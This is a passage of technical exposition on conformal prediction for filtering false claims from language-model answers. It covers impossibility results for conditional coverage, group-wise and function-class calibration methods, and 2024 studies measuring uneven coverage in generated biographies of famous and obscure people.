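Perhaps an operator could give up on single prompts and ask only that no sizeable group does badly, without having to name the groups in advance. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied this relaxation in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Their condition fixes a minimum share δ and requires

P(A | X in S) ≥ 1−α for every subset S of prompts with total probability at least δ,

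where A is again the event that the output is acceptable. With δ = 0.015, the condition protects any topic that makes up 1.5% of prompts. It also protects every arbitrary collection of that size, such as half of the chess questions together with a few hundred unrelated questions about tax.

Ordinary marginal calibration can achieve this if the operator sets the overall error level to αδ. Even if all the failures fell inside S, the failure rate there would be at most αδ/δ = α. For the topic with 1.5% of prompts and α = 0.1, the overall error level is 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015, so the system needs marginal coverage of 99.85%. Out of 100,000 prompts, 1,500 are on the topic and at most 150 fail on average. If all 150 failures were on the topic, 1,350 of its 1,500 prompts, or 90%, would still succeed.

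Barber and colleagues proved that, for nonatomic inputs, no method can do substantially better than this solution, even though it makes the system more cautious on every prompt and does not identify which prompts are hard.

When no prompt occurs twice, choosing a set of prompts also chooses a set of labelled answers. The proof uses this by replacing the population with a very long random list of M cases. Drawing n+1 cases from the list is almost the same as drawing them from the population, because the chance of drawing any case twice is at most about n²/M. The list is itself a possible population, so the guarantee must hold on it for every subset of prompts with enough probability, including the prompts whose answers contain the model's most confident falsehoods. Coverage must therefore reach 1−α within any collection of labelled cases with probability δ or more, even one chosen by looking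 at the labels.

Now apply this to a filter with a fixed threshold. Collect all the cases on which it fails, and add successes until the collection has probability δ. At most a fraction α of the collection may be failures, so failures can make up at most αδ of all cases. That is exactly marginal coverage of 1−αδ. (If the failures alone had probability δ or more, coverage within them would be zero, which the guarantee forbids.)

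A threshold that varies with the calibration set, or a rule that tosses coins, leaves a little more room. The theorem's exact bound allows for this. For predictions of a number, it is

average interval length ≥ the minimum over c of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] × L(1−cαδ),

where c runs from 0 to 1 and L(1−t) is the shortest average length possible at marginal coverage 1−t for someone who knows the population perfectly. For a filter, the corresponding rule applies strict filtering at error level cαδ with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and otherwise shows the answer unfiltered. At c = 1 it always filters strictly, and at c = 0 it becomes the coin toss described earlier.

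If prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, an interval with 99.85% coverage is 1.93 times as wide as one with 90%, and choosing the best c makes it barely narrower. For a filter, the number of extra claims deleted depends on how confidently the model states its worst falsehoods. An error level of 0.0015 requires at least 666 calibration prompts. With 666 to 1,332 prompts, the worst calibration answer sets the threshold, so a single confident falsehood about chess would cause the filter to delete claims from answers about heart drugs.

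If the operator names the topic in advance, random collection yields the nine examples needed after about 600 prompts on average, close to the 666 above. But the strict threshold would then apply only to that topic.

### The remaining options

Naming groups in advance works because it prevents anyone from choosing a subset by its outcomes. Barber and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to measure how many groups an operator can name before the problem returns. This dimension is the largest number of points that a collection of groups can divide in every possible way. If a system represents each prompt as a list of d numbers, and the collection contains every group that a single flat boundary can separate from the rest, the dimension is d+1. Once the dimension reaches 2n+2, where n is the number of calibration prompts, guaranteeing coverage on every group in the collection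 is as demanding as guaranteeing it on every subset. With 1,024 numbers per prompt, the dimension reaches this threshold for any calibration set of up to 511 prompts. The result applies to methods that guarantee coverage for all exchangeable data. For methods that guarantee it only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues could prove the same only when the dimension is much larger than n².

If the dimension is well below δn/(log n)², useful guarantees are possible. The method finds every sufficiently large group that contains the new prompt, computes a threshold for each, and applies the strictest. It handles overlapping groups, but searching through all of them may be impractical, and the paper leaves efficient computation as an open problem. Mondrian calibration is the easy case because it uses a short list of groups that don't overlap. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity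 of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists another partial workaround, which requires errors to balance out under each function in a chosen class of functions of the input.

Named groups still need calibration examples. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) considers data from separate environments, which could be hospitals or, for a language model, topics. It concludes that a distribution-free guarantee for each particular new environment is essentially impossible, although a guarantee for a weighted average over environments is possible.

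The other option is to make assumptions about the population. Lei and Wasserman assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Their method divides the inputs into small cells, calibrates within each one and shrinks the cells as data accumulate, so that coverage approaches the target at every input. Convergence is slow when inputs have many features. At one moderate level of smoothness, their lower bound implies that halving the worst error in the prediction sets takes about 16 times as much data with one feature and about 8,000 times as much with ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the stronger assumption of a linear model with normally distributed errors, a method cited by Vovk achieves exact coverage at every input. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could maintain coverage within small groups when the population is well behaved and fall back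 to marginal coverage when it is not.

Smoothness is a risky assumption for prompts. Replacing a famous surgeon's name with an obscure one changes two words of a question and may turn a reliable answer into an invented one. The calibration data can't show whether the assumption holds at an unseen prompt, for the same reason that they couldn't distinguish the botanist's two worlds.

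## Guarantees for overlapping groups and continuous features (2022–2023)

Calibrating each topic separately requires groups that don't overlap, and it can't use continuous features such as obscurity. Two papers removed these restrictions, and later methods for language models build on both. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) calibrated thresholds for overlapping groups. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaced groups with functions of the input, including continuous functions, and proved guarantees that hold even for small calibration sets.

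Neither paper deals with language models. Their experiments use census records, crime statistics and microscope images. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) later showed that the second construction also works for claim filters. The construction requires only that deleting claims never makes an acceptable answer unacceptable and that an empty answer counts as a success, and filters meet both conditions.

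### An example with two groups

Suppose an operator names two groups, medical prompts and obscure prompts, and wants 90% coverage in each group and overall. A quarter of prompts are medical only, a quarter obscure only, a quarter both and a quarter neither. Within each of these four kinds, calibration scores are spread evenly over a range of width 0.5. The table shows the thresholds that four methods would set given the exact ranges, with the resulting coverage in brackets.

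| Kind of prompt | Range of scores | Single threshold | Strictest group threshold | Regression | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05–0.55 | 0.75 (100%) | 0.75 (100%) | 0.475 (85%) | 0.50 (90%) |
| Medical only | 0.15–0.65 | 0.75 (100%) | 0.85 (100%) | 0.625 (95%) | 0.60 (90%) |
| Obscure only | 0.25–0.75 | 0.75 (100%) | 0.85 (100%) | 0.725 (95%) | 0.70 (90%) |
| Both | 0.45–0.95 | 0.75 (60%) | 0.85 (80%) | 0.875 (85%) | 0.90 (90%) |

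The single threshold reaches 90% coverage overall but fails on 40% of the prompts that are both medical and obscure, so coverage is only 80% among medical prompts and 80% among obscure ones.

Barber and colleagues' strictest-threshold method sets a threshold of 0.85 for both the medical and obscure groups. Both groups then reach 90% coverage, but overall coverage rises to 95%, and the filter deletes true claims from prompts that didn't need such a high threshold. When Jung and colleagues tested this method on simulated data, it overcovered nearly every group.

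### Patching the worst group

One of Jung and colleagues' two algorithms, BatchMVP, starts with a single threshold and repeatedly corrects the worst failure. In each round it sorts the prompts into cells, where a cell contains the prompts of one named group that currently have the same threshold. For every cell it computes

(share of all prompts in the cell) × (coverage in the cell − target coverage)².

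It then resets the threshold of the cell with the largest value so that coverage there meets the target. The loop ends when the sum of these values over thresholds is below a tolerance ε in every group.

In the example, let the named groups be medical prompts, obscure prompts and all prompts. At the starting threshold of 0.75, medical prompts make up half the total and have 80% coverage, so their squared gap from the 90% target, weighted by their share, is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Obscure prompts have the same value. Say the first patch goes to the medical prompts and raises their threshold to 0.85. The prompts left at 0.75 now have 100% coverage, so the second patch lowers their threshold to 0.65. Obscure prompts then have two thresholds, with 80% coverage at each. Four more patches separate the four kinds of prompt and bring each to exactly 90% coverage.

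The overlap reached 90% even though the operator never named it as a group, because its prompts ended up with their own threshold and the algorithm aims for the target within every combination of group and threshold. Jung and colleagues call this multivalid coverage. It excludes methods that meet a target by mixing extremes, such as a filter that sometimes deletes everything and otherwise deletes nothing. But if two kinds of medical prompt share a threshold, the guarantee applies only to their average.

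The proof that the loop ends uses the pinball loss, which measures how far a threshold t is from a calibration score S:

loss = (1−α)(S − t) if t is too low, and α(t − S) if t is too high.

At α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Every patch reduces the average loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss can't go below zero, so the patching must end. The guaranteed reduction requires that the scores don't bunch too closely around any value. In claim filtering they do, because every answer without a false claim has the same calibration score, but adding a little random noise spreads them out. The worst-case number of rounds grows as 1/ε², but the loop averaged 46 rounds on the simulated data and 11 on California census data.

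Because the error is weighted by group size, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share p of all prompts, its coverage can miss the target by up to √(ε/p), where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.0001, coverage stays within 1.4 percentage points of the target for a group with half the prompts, but only within 10 points for a group with 1% of them.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) uses a simpler loop for its experiments on generated biographies, one that doesn't divide groups by threshold. It finds the group with the largest size-weighted error and gives the whole group one new threshold, calculated from that group's calibration scores. A patch can therefore erase an earlier one wherever two groups overlap. In the example, the first patch would raise the threshold for medical prompts to 0.85, and a later patch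 for all prompts would return it to 0.75. The proof for the original loop doesn't cover such overwriting, and Liu and Wu stop the loop when the worst error no longer falls.

### Regression with a term for each group

Jung and colleagues' other algorithm, BatchGCP, needs no loop. It gives each prompt the threshold

g(x) = β₀ + (the sum of β_G over all groups G that contain x),

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the average pinball loss on the calibration set. This is quantile regression, a standard technique, with group membership as the input.

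Minimising the pinball loss equalises coverage across groups. A slight increase in the coefficient for medical prompts lowers the loss on each medical prompt whose threshold was too low, at a rate of 1−α, and raises it on each one already covered, at a rate of α. At the minimum these changes cancel, which happens when exactly 1−α of the medical prompts are covered. The same reasoning applies to every group with its own coefficient, however much the groups overlap.

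In the example, the regression sets β₀ = 0.475 and adds 0.15 for medical prompts and 0.25 for obscure ones. Coverage is 90% in both groups and overall, but only 85% where the groups overlap. The additive formula raises the threshold for medical prompts by the same amount whether or not they are obscure, but the ideal increase is 0.10 for well-known subjects and 0.20 for obscure ones. Adding a coefficient for the overlap would fix this, but each combination of groups would then have its own threshold, as in Mondrian calibration. The additive version needs less data when there are many combinations. With 20 subjects and three levels of popularity, it has 22 coefficients instead of 60 thresholds.

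Jung and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups and a 90% coverage target. In every group, coverage was almost exactly 90% with BatchGCP and within about one percentage point of that with BatchMVP. A single threshold undercovered the noisier groups and overcovered the others. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports the same pattern for BatchGCP in a similar test, with prediction intervals about as long as those from a single threshold. These results are limited evidence about rare topics, because each group in Jung and colleagues' simulation contained about half of the 15,000 calibration examples, and their census experiments left out the four racial categories with the least data.

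### From single prompts to a class of functions

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès began with pointwise coverage itself. Let A be the event that the output is acceptable, and let 1_A equal 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The coverage error at a prompt x is

e(x) = P(A | X = x) − (1−α).

Now weight the errors by any function f of the prompt and take the average:

E[f(X)(1_A − (1−α))] = E[f(X)e(X)].

If the coverage error is zero at every prompt, this average is zero for every f. Conversely, if the average is zero for every f, it is zero when f is e itself, so E[e(X)²] = 0 and the error is zero everywhere except on prompts with a combined probability of zero. Pointwise coverage at exactly 1−α is therefore equivalent to zero weighted error for every function f.

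Since no useful method can achieve that for every f without assumptions, Gibbs and colleagues require it only for f in a chosen function class F. If F contains only constants, the condition reduces to marginal coverage. If F consists of all weighted sums of group indicators, which equal 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition gives coverage in every group. In general, the operator picks d features of a prompt, such as topic, the logarithm of a person's page views or an estimate of difficulty, and F consists of all their weighted sums.

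The operator can then fit thresholds from the same class, F. The argument about nudging a coefficient works for any feature, so minimising the pinball loss over F also balances the coverage errors under every f in F.

### Adding the new prompt to the fit

BatchGCP fits its coefficients to the calibration prompts alone. With many coefficients, the thresholds fit those prompts better than new ones, so coverage on new prompts is too low. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the shortfall was already noticeable with one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration examples.

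Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because its rank argument counts the new prompt along with the calibration prompts. Gibbs and colleagues do the same for regression. The new prompt's calibration score is unknown, so they test every value it could have:

1. Guess a score S for the new prompt.
2. Fit the quantile regression to all n+1 prompts, using S for the new one. Call the fitted threshold function g_S.
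3. Accept the guess if S is no higher than g_S(X_{n+1}), the fitted threshold at the new prompt.

The threshold for the new prompt is the highest accepted guess,

τ = sup{S : S ≤ g_S(X_{n+1})}.

Raising the guess raises the fitted threshold, but only up to a point. When the guess is above τ, it is always higher than the fitted threshold.

The true score is one of the possible guesses. When S equals it, the regression treats all n+1 prompts alike, and its errors balance across them:

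(1/(n+1)) Σ f(X_i)(1{S_i ≤ g_S(X_i)} − (1−α)) = 0 for every f in F,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Under exchangeability, the new prompt's expected term is the same as the average over all n+1, so it is zero as well. That is the required guarantee.

The fitted thresholds usually exactly equal some of the scores, generally as many as there are coefficients. The method counts those prompts as covered, which can push coverage above the target. For any non-negative f, the method therefore guarantees coverage of at least 1−α.

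Randomising the threshold restores equality. Take the nine calibration scores from the earlier filtering example, of which the three highest are 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94, and set α = 0.25. With only a constant in the class, the regression returns the eighth smallest of ten scores, which are the nine calibration scores and a guess for the test score. A guess of 0.85 is rejected because it exceeds the fitted threshold of 0.80. The highest accepted guess is 0.80, which is also the split conformal threshold. A threshold of 0.80 gives 80% coverage, and the next lower threshold, 0.67, gives 70%. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives exactly 75%.

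With more features, the regression itself determines the odds of accepting a guess. Solving it also gives each prompt a number η, called a dual variable, which is −α if the prompt's score is below the fitted threshold, 1−α if it is above, and somewhere between these values if the two are equal. The randomised method draws a number U uniformly from the range −α to 1−α and accepts a guess only if the new prompt's η is no greater than U, which happens with probability 1−α−η. At the optimum, the sum of η_i f(X_i) over all n+1 prompts is exactly zero for every f in F, even with ties, so the weighted coverage error is also exactly zero on average. In the small example, α is 0.25 and η is 0.25 for guesses between 0.67 and 0.80, so the method accepts each of them with probability 0.5, which is the fair coin.

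The randomised threshold can filter the same answer to the same prompt differently on two occasions. Cherian and colleagues still prefer it for claim filters because the non-randomised threshold can be too strict.

Because η never decreases as the guess rises, a computer can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the search range instead of testing every guess. For a regression without a penalty, a faster method fits the calibration set once and makes a small update for each new prompt. Later papers don't always distinguish the two constructions. For example, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes BatchGCP with the new prompt included in the fit.

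### Each weighting is a population of prompts

If f is never negative, its guarantee has a concrete meaning. Dividing by the average of f turns the condition into

P_f(A) = E[f(X)1_A] / E[f(X)] = 1−α,

where P_f is the probability when prompt x turns up f(x)/E[f(X)] times as often as before. A function that equals 1 on medical prompts and 0 elsewhere describes a population of medical prompts only. If f is difficulty, hard prompts become more common. When half the prompts have a difficulty of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the reweighted population is 20% easy and 80% hard.

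The same threshold rule meets the target for all such populations in the class, whereas earlier covariate-shift methods weight the calibration data for one particular shift. Both approaches require the chance of an error on any given prompt to stay the same.

A guarantee for a continuous feature still holds only on average. Suppose difficulty takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, with coverage of 85%, 100% and 85% respectively. Overall coverage is 90%, and coverage weighted by difficulty is also (0.5 × 100% + 1 × 85%)/1.5 = 90%. A function class containing a constant and difficulty would therefore allow this result, even though the easiest and hardest prompts are undercovered. Adding the square of difficulty to the class would rule it out.

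Features can also express uncertainty about which group a prompt belongs to. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, assuming that the experiment behind a new image would be unknown. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from each experiment and used these probabilities as features. Coverage was close to 90% across experiments and cell types, whereas it varied widely under a single threshold. A topic classifier's probabilities could be used the same way for prompts. The formal guarantee would then apply to prompts weighted by those probabilities, and it would hold for the true topics only to the extent that the classifier was accurate. *SpeedCP* (2025), which speeds up a more flexible version of the method, also distinguishes estimated features from the true ones behind them.

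### What a larger class costs

Without randomisation, and if the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in a group G lies between

1−α and 1−α + d/((n+1)P(G)),

where d is the number of groups. The quantity (n+1)P(G) is roughly the number of calibration prompts in the group. With 20 groups and 100 calibration prompts in one of them, the extra term is 20 percentage points, so coverage in that group could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. If the same 100 prompts had a threshold of their own, the excess would be at most one point. Adding features never breaks the lower bound, but it can make the filter delete more than necessary.

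In the extreme case, the class has at least as many independent features as there are prompts in the fit. The regression can then fit every score exactly, including any guess at the new prompt's score, so every guess is accepted, the threshold is infinite, and the filter deletes everything. The randomised version is no more useful, because all its dual variables are zero and it becomes the coin-toss filter, which deletes everything with probability 1−α.

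Irrelevant features cause problems well before that point. Gibbs and colleagues simulated outcomes unrelated to any of the features. As they added features, the prediction intervals grew longer and the largest coverage error across the features increased, with or without randomisation. Both BatchGCP's plain regression and the new method got worse, but the coverage errors grew much faster for plain regression.

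A very rich class therefore needs a penalty that discourages complicated threshold functions. The penalty makes useful output possible, but opens a gap in coverage. When the regression minimises the pinball loss plus a penalty R(g), the errors no longer balance at zero. With randomisation, the result is

P_f(A) = 1−α − E[slope of R at the fitted g in the direction f] / E[f(X)].

Roughly speaking, a region is undercovered if it needs a much higher threshold than its surroundings and the penalty flattens the threshold function there. Unpenalised functions keep their full guarantee, so an operator could leave a few important topics unpenalised and penalise the remaining variation.

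Gibbs and colleagues took a similar approach to predicting violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities for calibration. They left the terms for racial composition unpenalised and penalised a flexible function of all the features, including age and income. Coverage met the 90% target under each racial weighting. The penalty weakens the guarantee for other weightings, but the operator can use the fit to estimate the coverage gap for any of them. Here the estimates indicated undercoverage in older communities and overcoverage in richer ones. For two weightings centred on particular communities, they closely matched the coverage measured over 200 random splits.

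The gap can be large for narrow weightings. One version of the penalty limits how steeply the threshold can change, and the gap is then at most the penalty's strength times the steepest slope of the weighting f, divided by the average of f. For a single evenly distributed feature and a triangular weighting centred on one value, halving the triangle's width doubles its slope and halves its average, so the bound quadruples. As the weighting narrows to a single prompt, the bound becomes useless, as it must given the impossibility results.

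### The average calibration set and the one in use

The two papers' guarantees also treat the calibration set differently. Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage on average over possible calibration sets and new prompts, as do Cherian and colleagues for claim filters. Jung and colleagues instead prove that, with high probability, the particular calibration set an operator has drawn gives approximately the right coverage in every group. Their guarantee is more useful to an operator who calibrates once and uses the result for months.

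A guarantee that holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set needs far more data than one that holds on average. For 20 groups that each contain half of all inputs, Jung and colleagues' bound requires nearly 80 billion calibration examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that BatchGCP's coverage is within five percentage points of a 90% target in every group. That figure assumes the most favourable values for the other quantities in the bound. By contrast, with 15,000 examples, Gibbs and colleagues' formula puts average coverage in each group between 90% and 90.3%. The maximum excess over 90% halves when the calibration set doubles, while halving the error in Jung and colleagues' bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

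The 80 billion comes from a loose worst-case proof and doesn't indicate how much data the method needs in practice. BatchGCP was almost exactly on target with 15,000 examples. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, overall coverage for individual calibration sets also stayed close to the target, even with many features, although they have no theorem guaranteeing this. Neither paper has a formula for overlapping groups as precise as the Beta distribution for separate topics. An operator can still check a particular group by labelling more prompts from it. With 100 of these prompts, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points.

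## First measurements of uneven coverage in generated biographies (2024)

In 2024 two teams measured how often guarantees that hold on average fail for particular groups when language models write the text. Both used biographies, which contain dozens of separate claims that a program can check against Wikipedia. Cherian and colleagues grouped the biographies' subjects by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. Liu and Wu used 77 overlapping groups, defined by attributes such as nationality and gender. The teams' models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, so the error rates are now out of date. But researchers were still testing new filters on the GPT-3.5 biographies as late as 2026.

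### Famous and obscure people

Cherian and colleagues sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a short biography of each person. Checking so many claims by hand would have cost too much, so a search algorithm fetched Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether they supported it.

A filtered biography was acceptable if it contained at most three false claims. The usual limit is zero, but the unfiltered text was poor. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* reuses 2,000 of these biographies, which average 27 claims each. One filter in its comparison kept 97% of the claims, and only 12% of the resulting biographies had no false claims.

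Cherian and colleagues divided the people into five groups by page views in January 2023. In each of 200 trials, they drew 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They compared a single threshold with one that varied as a cubic function of page views, fitted with the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues. The single threshold failed more often than permitted for people with few page views and less often than permitted for people with many. The cubic threshold brought the groups close to the target by keeping fewer claims about little-known people and more about famous ones.

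The even coverage across those five groups was an experimental finding that the theory did not guarantee. The theory guarantees coverage only under weightings that are cubic functions of page views, and no cubic equals 1 inside one group and 0 everywhere else. The finding is less certain for small groups. One group held 1.5% of the people, or about 128. If its true coverage is 90%, coverage measured on 128 people has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Repeating the split 200 times doesn't remove that error, because every trial draws on the same 128 people.

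*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* gives exact figures for its sample, with three groups by page views and no false claims allowed. Each of its 30 trials used 1,500 biographies for calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows coverage for the least- and most-viewed groups under a single threshold and under Cherian and colleagues' prompt-dependent one, with the share of all claims kept:

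| Target | Single: least viewed | Single: most viewed | Single: claims kept | Prompt-dependent: least viewed | Prompt-dependent: most viewed | Prompt-dependent: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 85% | 2% | 79% | 81% | 19% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% | 1% | 88% | 92% | 11% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 95% | 6% |

At the 80% target, the single threshold let a false claim through in 26% of biographies of the least-viewed people and 15% of biographies of the most-viewed. The gap shrinks from 11 points to one as the target rises, but the filter also becomes much less useful. At the 90% target it keeps about 1% of the claims, so most biographies must be empty. Empty biographies count as successes, so a filter this strict will have similar error rates for both groups.

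The prompt-dependent threshold almost closed the gap at 80%. At 90% it left a four-point gap, as the single threshold did. The paper attributes such misses to the method's linear threshold functions, which may not follow the chosen groups closely. The difference in claims kept is too large to come from page views alone, and Cherian and colleagues' full method can also retrain the confidence scores.

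The paper also sorts the same biographies into low-, medium- and high-risk groups by warning signs in the text, such as length, frequent numbers and words like "always". At the 80% target, the single threshold covers 81% of each group. Checking coverage only by writing style would have missed the 11-point gap between obscure and famous people.

### Nationality, gender and other overlapping groups

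Liu and Wu chose people from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, because users might plausibly ask a model about them. They found 8,541 with entries in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and asked Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct for a biography of each. Llama's biographies averaged 24 claims and Mistral's 35. Liu and Wu also used Llama 2, and to a lesser extent a second language model, to split the biographies into claims and check those claims against Wikipedia passages.

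Five attributes from Wikidata defined the groups:

- nationality, in four world regions
- sex or gender
- whether the person plays professional sport
- whether the person has an entry in the film database IMDb
- the number of properties that Wikidata lists for the person, in four bands from under 25 to 100 or more

Liu and Wu formed 77 groups from single attribute values and pairs of values, and left out any with less than 5% of the test set. A person can belong to up to 15 groups. Each of ten random splits used about 6,800 people for calibration and 1,700 for testing.

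They tested two methods that ignore groups and a group-aware version of each. The first method was the ordinary single threshold, with their patching loop as the group-aware version. The second was a quantile regression that sets the threshold from the pattern of confidence scores within a biography, and its group-aware version adds a term for each attribute value. The confidence scores came from three sources: agreement with four further biographies of the same person, the model's probability that a claim is true, and the model's rating of its confidence from 1 to 5.

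Overall, the two methods without group information met their targets almost exactly at every level from 50% to 90%, but within groups they missed by as much as ten percentage points on average in some settings. The group-aware versions had a lower average error with both models and all three kinds of confidence score. They also kept about as many claims per biography, so the improvement did not come from deleting more text.

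The average conceals groups that got worse. For the 90% target and scores based on agreement between biographies, Liu and Wu list the five groups that gained most from group information and the five that lost most. Their average coverage errors, in percentage points before and after, were:

| Method and model | Five groups that gained most | Five groups that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, Llama | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
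| Threshold, Mistral | 3.6 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Regression, Llama | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Regression, Mistral | 7.3 → 1.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

Selecting groups by how much they changed exaggerates the errors in both columns. Chance also accounts for much of the smaller errors. The smallest groups had about 85 people in the test set, and for a group that size with a true coverage of exactly 90%, the measured coverage would miss the target by 2.6 points on average. The single threshold's errors of three to four points are not much larger than that, but the regression's errors of six to seven points are much harder to attribute to chance.

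For both models, the five groups that gained most from adding group terms to the regression all consisted of people with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Among North Americans in that band, the error on Mistral's biographies fell from 8.0 points to 1.4. Adjusting the threshold to the confidence scores in each biography evidently did not make up for leaving out how obscure the person was. It may have made the error worse, if the scores mean something different for obscure people.

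The single threshold shows no such pattern. People with 100 or more Wikidata properties appear among its most improved groups at least as often as people with fewer than 25. Liu and Wu measure absolute error, so a famous group with 94% coverage and an obscure one with 86% both count as four points off a 90% target. Their figures therefore can't show which groups kept too many false claims and which lost true claims unnecessarily.

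In some sample outputs, the patched threshold restored true claims that the single threshold had removed. The single threshold kept nine claims about H. G. Wells, while the patched one kept 17, all of them correct according to the automatic checker. For the philosopher Anaximander, the single threshold kept no claims and the patched one kept five.

### Why coverage improved less than calibration

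Liu and Wu also applied group information to individual claims. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are true. Calibration doesn't measure whether a whole biography is free of errors, but like coverage, it can fail within groups.

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between a score and the share of claims that were true at that score. Platt scaling, a standard method, gave Llama's biographies an error of 0.00022 over the whole dataset and 0.058 in the worst group. That group was people from Europe and the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps of 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 points in the worst group. Adding group terms reduced the largest error in any group to 0.0063, a typical gap of about eight points.

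Group information sometimes cut the calibration errors tenfold, but Liu and Wu note that coverage never improved as much. One possible reason they give is that coverage has a smaller calibration set, since each biography supplies 24 or 35 labelled claims but only one coverage outcome, acceptable or not. The other is that conformal prediction within groups may be a harder problem for language models.

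Part of the contrast arises because calibration error is squared and coverage error isn't, which makes the same improvement look larger for calibration. In the five groups of Mistral biographies where calibration gained most from group terms, the squared error fell thirteenfold, from 0.0366 to 0.0028, but the typical unsquared gap fell from 19 points to about five. In the five groups where coverage gained most, the regression's error fell from 7.3 points to 1.7, a slightly larger proportional improvement. For the patched thresholds, coverage still improved less than calibration when both were measured on the same scale.

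Small samples probably explain much of the remaining coverage error. Liu and Wu repeated the study on 683 people from an earlier collection of biographies, with 546 for calibration and 137 for testing. Group information still improved calibration, but made almost no difference to the average coverage error. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. With the same 5% cut-off, the smallest groups would have only seven people in the test set. Even if true coverage were 90%, coverage measured on seven people would miss that target by nearly ten points on average, so the test could not have detected an improvement of a few points.

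The design of the methods may also have contributed. To save computation, the group-aware regression had terms only for single attributes, although the evaluation included pairs. An additive formula can miss the coverage target where groups overlap. Liu and Wu also penalised the regression's coefficients, which enforces balance between groups less strictly. The agreement-based scores took about five values, because each claim was compared with four other biographies. With so few values, a small change in a threshold often has no effect, but a slightly larger one deletes many claims at once.

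### Popularity as a stand-in for rarity

A model's training data probably contains less about a minor botanist than about a film star. Cherian and colleagues used page views, and Liu and Wu used the number of Wikidata properties as a proxy for the amount of information online, because neither team could count how often each person appeared in the training data.

Page views and the length of a Wikidata entry don't always match how much has been written about a person. An actor who died in January 2023 might have had a surge in page views that month, but the amount of older text about them would not have changed. A medieval theologian may have few page views but a large scholarly literature. Wikidata properties include identifiers in outside catalogues, so an athlete listed in many sports databases may have a long entry even if little prose has been written about them.

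Page views are only a proxy for the amount of training data about a person, but this hardly matters for calibration. An operator who promises 90% coverage for people with few page views needs to look up page views but doesn't need to explain why the model fails. The proxy matters more for concluding that scarce training data caused the errors, or for applying the result to prompts that have no page views, such as a question about tax law.

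Both studies labeled a claim false if Wikipedia passages did not support it. Articles about obscure people tend to be short, so true claims about them are more likely to be missing and counted as errors. This would make coverage look worse for obscure people even if the model were equally accurate about everyone. False claims can also pass the check. One that passed in Liu and Wu was that Anaximander's work has survived to the present day, when only a fragment of it has. Hand-checking a few hundred biographies at each level of popularity would show how much of the gap is real.

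Liu and Wu also drew their sample from people who appear in Google searches or in the articles that answer them. Even their least documented group may be better known than most people in Wikipedia, and the 5% cut-off removes the rarest combinations.

Finally, Liu and Wu summarise coverage errors by the mean over groups, which can hide a large error in one group. If 76 groups are off by 2.6 points and one by 33, the mean is only three points. They report the worst group for calibration, but for coverage they give only the mean and the groups that changed most. Someone in the worst-covered group would want to know the size of its error, whether it was over- or under-covered, and how many people the error was measured on.

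### Later tests by topic, gender and language

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* also provides the clearest later comparisons by type of question. On medical questions with an 80% target, the single threshold covered 81% of requests for information, 80% of requests to interpret a symptom and 79% of requests for advice. This 2-point spread is much smaller than the 11-point gap the same answers had shown between low and high risk of false claims.

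The paper also tests questions that specialists wrote about their own fields, with human labels instead of automatic ones. Single-threshold coverage was 92% in biology and medicine, 91% in technology and the physical sciences, and 90% elsewhere. But the target was 80%, and coverage stayed at about 91% when the target rose to 95%. Because coverage barely changed with the target, these results are weak evidence about differences between fields. Most of the answers in these collections also came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results aren't evidence about newer models, even though the paper was published in 2026. Work on thresholds learned from the prompt tested coverage by topic on more recent models, and Ye and colleagues examined differences by difficulty.

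Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, applied Cherian and colleagues' group-dependent thresholds to a system that looks up documents before answering, using Wikipedia and medical questions. They scored each claim by its similarity to a retrieved document, multiplied by that document's similarity to the question. This kept up to 60% more of the good claims than filtering without the documents, at the same level of reliability. The result does not show how much retrieval narrows the gap between well-documented and obscure subjects.

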